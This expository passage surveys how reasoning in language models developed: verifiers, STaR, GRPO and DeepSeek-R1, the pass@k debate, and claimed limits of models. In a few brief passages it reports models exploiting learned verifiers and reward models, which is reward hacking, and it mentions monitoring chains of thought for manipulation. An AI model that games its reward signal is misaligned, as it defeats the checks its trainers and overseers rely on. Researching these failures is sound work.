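With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With any constant r above zero, the probability settles at r / (f + r) instead of falling to zero. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the equivalent result for repeated revision of an answer, and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a similar two-state model by Liu and Meng. With f at 1%, the probability of being on the right track is:

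| Steps | No recovery | r = 5% | r = 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 83% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 83% | 95% |

LeCun's concern had some basis in the models of the time. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulated in generated text. Models without reasoning training also seem to recover from errors less often. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that models without this training mostly corrected themselves after a visible problem, such as a contradiction, while reasoning models also went back to check steps that showed no obvious error.

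But a model cannot detect some errors, and it cannot undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. In these cases, r is zero and LeCun's formula still applies. If each step had a 0.01% chance of such an error, a model would avoid them in 90% of 1,000-step tasks but only 37% of 10,000-step tasks.

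## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, from 2022

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, but kept most of its training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025. It used two techniques that researchers already knew by 2022, checking final answers automatically and training a model on its own correct solutions. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

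### Choosing among 100 solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K word problems and found that scores on them rose slowly with model size. Extrapolating from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% of the problems.

They therefore trained a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions:

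1. Fine-tune a model on the training problems for two passes.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train the verifier to predict these labels.

For a new problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and a program returns the one the verifier scores highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Labelling the solutions required no human judgement, but solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were also labelled correct.

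The smaller model's scores rose as it generated more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Longer fine-tuning kept improving accuracy with one attempt but sharply reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, because its solutions became less varied. Researchers later found the same trade-off in reinforcement learning.

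### Training on successful reasoning

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used correct answers to select training data. The model starts with about ten worked examples in its prompt and writes reasoning and an answer for every training problem. A program keeps the solutions with correct answers, and the original model trains on them. The improved model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

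This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward R of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which to change the parameters is then the average of:

R × ∇ log P(reasoning, answer | problem)

The second factor is the change that would make the solution more probable. If R is 0, the whole term is 0, which has the same effect as discarding the solution. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it never solves, and progress eventually stops. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each problem it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed this hint before training on the result.

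They tested the method on GPT-J, the model that Toolformer later started from. The scores are percentages of right answers:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, a model trained this way nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger. The GSM8K score doubled but stayed low. The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the start, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses let bad reasoning into the training data.

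### Judging each step

A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains a mistake, but not where. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to judge each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4, stopping at the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset.

A verifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. Five steps at 98% give a score of 90%, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 9%. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. A verifier trained only on final answers did slightly better than a majority vote but clearly worse than the step-level verifier. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training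 data, accuracy was 72.9% with the step-level verifier, 63.8% with the final-answer verifier and 61.3% with the majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues had trained the two verifiers on different solutions, so they also ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions, with their large verifier providing the labels instead of humans. Step-level labels still produced the better verifier. The researchers did not use the verifiers to train the model that wrote the solutions.

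Later work made step labels easier to produce but gave reasons to doubt that they are necessary. One method scores a step by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. But *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data covers the possible solutions well enough, learning from final answers is not fundamentally harder than learning from step labels. The extra data needed grows at most as a fixed power of the number of steps, though this could still be a lot in practice. Step scores are also a risky reward for reinforcement learning. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes without reasoning any better.

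### A larger model or more computation per question

Both voting and verifiers improve answers by using more computation on each question. This computation is called test-time compute or thinking time. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined when adding more of it is a better use of computation than a larger model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned either to revise its solutions or to score the steps in them.

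The best strategy depended on how difficult the question was. Revising one solution several times worked well on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder questions benefited more from trying different approaches and searching among them with a verifier. Adapting the strategy to the difficulty worked as well as the usual method of choosing the best of many independent solutions, and used about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which involved generating 2,048 solutions per question.

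They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation for training and use. A training token takes about three times as much computation as a generated one. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, trains on X tokens and later generates Y tokens, the smaller one can generate this many tokens for each of the larger one's:

M + 3(M − 1)X / Y

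With M = 14, this is 53 if the larger model generates as many tokens as it trained on. The figure rises to 404 if the model generates a tenth as many and falls to about 18 if it generates ten times as many. Giving a small model a lot of thinking time is therefore most attractive when a service will generate few tokens relative to the number used in training.

Snell and colleagues found that the smaller model often did better on easy and medium questions. On hard ones, the result depended on how much text the models had to generate. Extra computation barely helped on the hardest questions, where more pretraining was more effective. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. But Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language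 Models*, compared methods across eight models and found that none was best in every case.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one failed.

Two charts that attracted particular attention plot accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, one against training compute and the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute. Companies now had two ways besides larger pretraining runs to turn more compute into better results.

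These are scores for one attempt per question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

A vote among 64 solutions raised o1's AIME score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%, so these older methods were still useful after the new training. People comparing answers strongly preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

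The announcement did not disclose the algorithm, the training data, the model's size or the amount of compute. OpenAI also hid the full chain of thought and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage, user experience and a wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Such monitoring would work only if the reasoning is faithful.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published that September, describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by training its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning, and gave it no worked solutions after pretraining. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to using the required format. A program checked mathematical answers against the known ones and ran tests on code.

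DeepSeek avoided using a learned verifier to reward reasoning because, in its experience, models learned to exploit such verifiers during long training. This choice restricted training to problems with checkable answers and excluded mathematical proofs.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, normally needs another network, often about as large as the model, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This is difficult for long reasoning, since the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

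Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. To keep the example simple, count only the reward for accuracy. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. Other groups of eight give:

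| Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on training. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Like STaR, GRPO has difficulty with problems the model never solves.

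The algorithm then maximises the group's average of:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, a right answer would stop increasing the objective once it had become 20% more probable. This keeps each update small. D measures drift from a reference model, as in RLHF, but DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps so that the model could change a great deal over the whole run. In a comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage was that it needed fewer computing resources.

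In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when a vote among 16 answers decided the final one, well above the average human contestant's score.

### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, with chains of thought reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward had no term for length. Longer reasoning left room to check results and try alternatives, which presumably made the answers correct more often. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 steps, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

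*DeepSeek-R1* describes a solution from the middle of training in which the model squares both sides of an equation twice, then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in such passages. The paper presents this reconsideration as a strategy the model developed without being taught.

Others doubt that the behaviour was new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies that trace it to the pretrained models, and reports similar reflection in pretrained models' own solutions to hard AIME problems. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained a lot of written reasoning, as well as web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore probably learned in pretraining how a writer corrects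 a mistake. Reinforcement learning made it correct mistakes much more often, and at points where doing so helped.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek made the second model, R1, in four stages:

1. **First fine-tuning.** The pretrained model trained on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style.
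2. **First reinforcement learning.** An additional reward measured the share of words in the right language. It made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The data consisted of about 600,000 correct reasoning solutions and 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks.
4. **Second reinforcement learning.** Checkable rewards continued, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

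| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

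The extra stages made R1 a much better assistant and hardly changed its AIME score. But R1-Zero still scored higher on the science questions and the Chinese olympiad, so making R1 more readable may have lowered its scores on those tests.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on solutions from R1, a technique called distillation, and released all the models for download. R1's reinforcement learning method spread quickly. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the dominant way to train reasoning models and GRPO as the standard algorithm.

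### Whether training adds abilities

A model's accuracy can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish the two using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ:

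| Attempts, k | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 256 | 99% |

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time. A single attempt at the second problem will probably fail, but 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, average accuracy rises from 21% to 45%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

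Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

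Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Programs are even harder to get right by luck because they must pass several tests. The trained models' solutions were also quite probable under the pretrained model, although that analysis covered only two AIME problems. By contrast, a small model distilled by training on R1's solutions outperformed the model it started from at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned methods from the larger model.

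These results are good evidence that the training runs of early 2025 mostly made existing abilities more reliable. That is still valuable, because a user with one question has no way to pick the right answer out of 256. When a program can check the answers, repeated attempts are also useful. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

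Yue and colleagues tested openly available models, none near the size of R1, and left open whether much longer training would change the result, so their findings do not rule out that reinforcement learning can add abilities. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested longer training in a study called ProRL, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, but on some mathematics tests pass@k stayed flat or fell. The original had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning alone can add to a pretrained model.

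Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to keep a model within the range of problems it could originally solve because, as in STaR, unsolved problems give no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can overcome this limit.

Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time. It would solve a ten-step problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would solve the long problem about 35% of the time. The original model could already do each step, but no realistic number of samples from it would have contained the whole solution. The distinction between "sharpening" and "new ability" is therefore less clear than the debate suggests, and it depends partly on how many attempts researchers allow. The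 open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 do not settle the matter unless someone also tests the underlying pretrained models with many attempts.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved even when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. Random rewards raised its score on 500 MATH problems by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

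This is puzzling because random rewards favour no answer over another on average. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data included test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably helped. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the network's internals and concluded that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. But it counts questions that the model gets right only after training as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

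*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives another explanation, in which the clipping step in the algorithm makes random rewards change how varied the model's outputs are. The researchers believe that Qwen's own training data did not include their training problems, but Qwen could still have memorised the test problems, and both effects could be present.

The puzzle also affects the pass@k evidence, because Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models. A model that has memorised some test problems may reproduce the answers if it gets enough attempts, which would make its range before training look wider than it was. But the same pattern appeared with a Llama model and on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, many of them after Qwen2.5's release in September 2024, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result.

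## Claimed limits of language models and how they fared, 2020 to 2026

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities is one of many disputes about what language models cannot do. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers published well-known arguments and experiments suggesting that models could not learn meaning from text, multiply long numbers, reverse a fact they had learned or solve unfamiliar puzzles. Newer models have passed many of the tests, but test scores can settle only some of these claims.

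### Four kinds of claim

The sentence "language models cannot multiply large numbers" could mean four different things:

| Kind of claim | What it would mean for multiplication | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem about an architecture | No transformer can multiply numbers of every length without writing out steps | An error in the proof or a false assumption |
| Fact about a training recipe | Training on questions and answers does not teach a model to multiply | A model that learns to multiply from the same training |
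| Snapshot of current models | The models of 2023 get most long products wrong | A flaw in the test; a better model makes the claim out of date |
| Thesis about understanding | A model that gets every product right still does not understand numbers | An argument against the definition of understanding |

People cause confusion when they quote a finding about the models of one period as if it were a theorem, or treat a high score as a rebuttal of a philosophical thesis. A theorem can also remain true but stop mattering in practice. The limits on fixed-depth transformers still hold, for example, but models avoid them by writing out their steps.

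### Meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey, which usually concern the world outside language. Text contains only the expressions, they argued, so training on more of it would not give a system access to the intents.

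They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it does not know what the words refer to.

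Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they expected any model trained only on text to fail too. That same year, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition problem it was given right, with solved examples in its prompt. The prediction was wrong, but their thesis does not depend on it. They can reply that a model trained on many sums and many stories about bears is still only reproducing patterns in what people wrote.

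A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues bears more directly on the thesis. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. A simple network could predict the contents of each square from the transformer's internal vectors, with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers edited those vectors to represent a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed to match. Training on text alone can therefore produce a working representation of the situation the text describes. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the list of moves fixes the board completely, while a conversation leaves most of the world unmentioned. Someone who defines meaning as a link to actual things can also deny that an internal board is enough for meaning.

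Bender and Koller limited their claim to models trained on text alone. Developers now also train many models on images, human preferences and the results of running code, so the argument applies to fewer systems.

### Long multiplication

Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models in 2023 on problems that combine many simple steps, including multiplication and logic puzzles. When asked for the answer directly, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time.

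Accumulating errors explain only part of that fall. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes 9 one-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If GPT-4 had made independent errors at a constant rate per product, its accuracy on the four-digit problems would have been about 0.59^(16/9), or 39%.

Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training data included written steps. They concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations they have seen instead of learning the general procedure. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a mistake becomes almost certain as problems grow. Like LeCun's argument about compounding errors, the proof does not cover a system that notices and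 corrects its mistakes.

The known theorems about transformers do not rule out multiplication. Circuits in TC⁰, the class that limits transformers without written steps, can multiply numbers of any length. Yuntian Deng and colleagues showed in 2024 that the obstacle was mainly the training. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to write out every step, then removed the steps from the training data a few at a time. The final model multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps, while ordinary training did not get past four digits. But the final model had trained on nine-digit problems, so the experiment did not test Dziri and colleagues' other finding, that models do not extend the procedure to longer numbers.

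### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described what they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. When the description came before the name in training, the model gave the correct name for a description 97% of the time, but the correct description for a name only 0.1% of the time.

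The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The training loss explains how a model can learn a fact in only one direction. For a text in which A comes before B, the loss contains the term −log P(B | A) but no term for P(A | B), so training can make B very likely after A without affecting how likely A is after B. The two would be linked in a consistent set of probabilities, but a network can store them separately. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so their trouble was with retrieving the fact from their parameters rather than with the logical step, much as people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards.

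The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained, and changing the training helps. Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta reduced the problem in 2024 by training on each text both forward and in reverse, keeping names intact. LLaDA, a 2025 model that learns to fill in missing words in any order, did better than GPT-4o at recalling the line before a given line of a poem. Neither result shows that ordinary next-token training overcomes the curse. When asked to name a person's child, a reasoning model can often get around it by listing likely people and checking who their parents are.

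### School mathematics with changed wording

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built a test called GSM-Symbolic from 100 problems in GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They turned each problem into a template, from which a program could produce 50 versions with different names and numbers. These changes should hardly affect a model that had learned to solve the problems.

In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a detail that sounded relevant but was not. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. These are approximate scores:

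| Model | GSM8K | Names and numbers changed | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 85% | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 95% | 93% | 77% |

The results with changed numbers are weak evidence against the better models. With 100 questions and 95% accuracy, chance gives a standard deviation of about two points, so it could explain small differences between versions. The results with irrelevant details added are much stronger evidence, because the details changed neither the arithmetic nor the answer. Like HANS, the 2019 test of shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another, GSM-NoOp showed models relying on a rule of thumb that usually works, in this case that every number in a school problem is needed.

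Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and do not reason logically. The scores support a narrower claim about the models of 2024. When problems included irrelevant details, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, fell 18 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o, so the weakness already depended on how a model was trained.

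### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing with pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

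"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which scores fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

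*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. River crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the original study marked models as failing them. This was a clear mistake, but it does not explain why Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Output length is a weaker objection. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution would need 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

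Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, but there were too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorised it. The result shows that the models could state the method. Shojaee and colleagues had not disputed this, and had found that their models failed to carry out the method even when the prompt contained it.

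Rare errors on individual moves could produce much of the apparent collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time, but at 99% per move it would succeed only 8% of the time. Rare errors cannot explain the river crossing result, where Claude made its first mistake after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that solutions to large river crossings are rare on the web.

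Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave each call to the model the current position and the method, and asked it for only one move. They chose every move by a vote among several calls. The researchers supplied the plan, so the experiment didn't test planning, but it showed that a system can carry out a very long procedure even if its model makes occasional mistakes.

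### Reasoning ruled out by definition

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that no score can show that a language model reasons. Common definitions describe reasoning as logical, systematic thinking. Højer describes a language model as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The current state is the text in the context window, and the parameters determine the probability of each next token. Nothing in this process enforces logic, so Højer prefers to call it inference, in the statistical sense of prediction from data.

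Language models can correctly be described as Markov chains, but this does not show that they cannot follow logical rules. Any computer with finite memory is also a process whose next state depends on its current one, including a computer that runs a proof checker.

Højer's proposed measurements are more useful. If two prompts are logically equivalent, a model should give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next, and the size of the difference shows how much irrelevant wording affects the model. GSM-Symbolic is close to such a test. A low score would be evidence against consistent reasoning, but by Højer's definition even a perfect score would not be evidence for reasoning.

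### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve memorised patterns, so they should fail on puzzles with new rules, however large they get.

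For years, results on the ARC-AGI test supported the claim that language models could not solve it. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, four years later, scored about 5%. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it partly on the public practice puzzles, but the scored puzzles were different. Because o3 was a reasoning model, its scores refuted the broad claim about language models but not the narrower claim that larger pretraining runs alone would not solve the test.

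ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, responded with harder ones. ARC-AGI-2 has more complicated grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans could solve all of them.

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
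| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Claude's score, and ARC Prize verified Astra's perfect score. The software around the model accounts for almost 30 points of Astra's result. Only the standard setup allows a fair comparison between the two models, and Claude is ahead there. But Astra can solve every game in the adapted setup, so the claim that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games no longer holds.

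### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

All of these tests use problems that people can already solve. In 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that nobody had been able to answer. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

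The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October, was a basic assumption of computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three variables in each clause. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that needs about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, that reduces the number of steps from 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 8 × 10²⁰, which is still far too many to be practical.

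Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that improvements of this kind must stop somewhere. Their hypothesis was that there is a constant c above zero for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI's algorithm needs about this many, apart from a smaller factor:

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any positive c. The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and C set to 1 for illustration, the exponent is 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13n when n is 2^10,000. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

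Anthropic's model found its own algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies verified their results with the proof checker Lean. According to Computational Complexity, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler versions, so experts could follow the main ideas and improve the presentation.

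OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use. It also doesn't lead to a faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### VP ≠ VNP

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

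determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, the determinant and the permanent both add up products, one for each way of choosing numbers so that every row and every column contributes exactly one. They differ only in that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, so adding them one by one is impractical. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only about n³ operations for n rows, but nobody has found a comparable one for the permanent.

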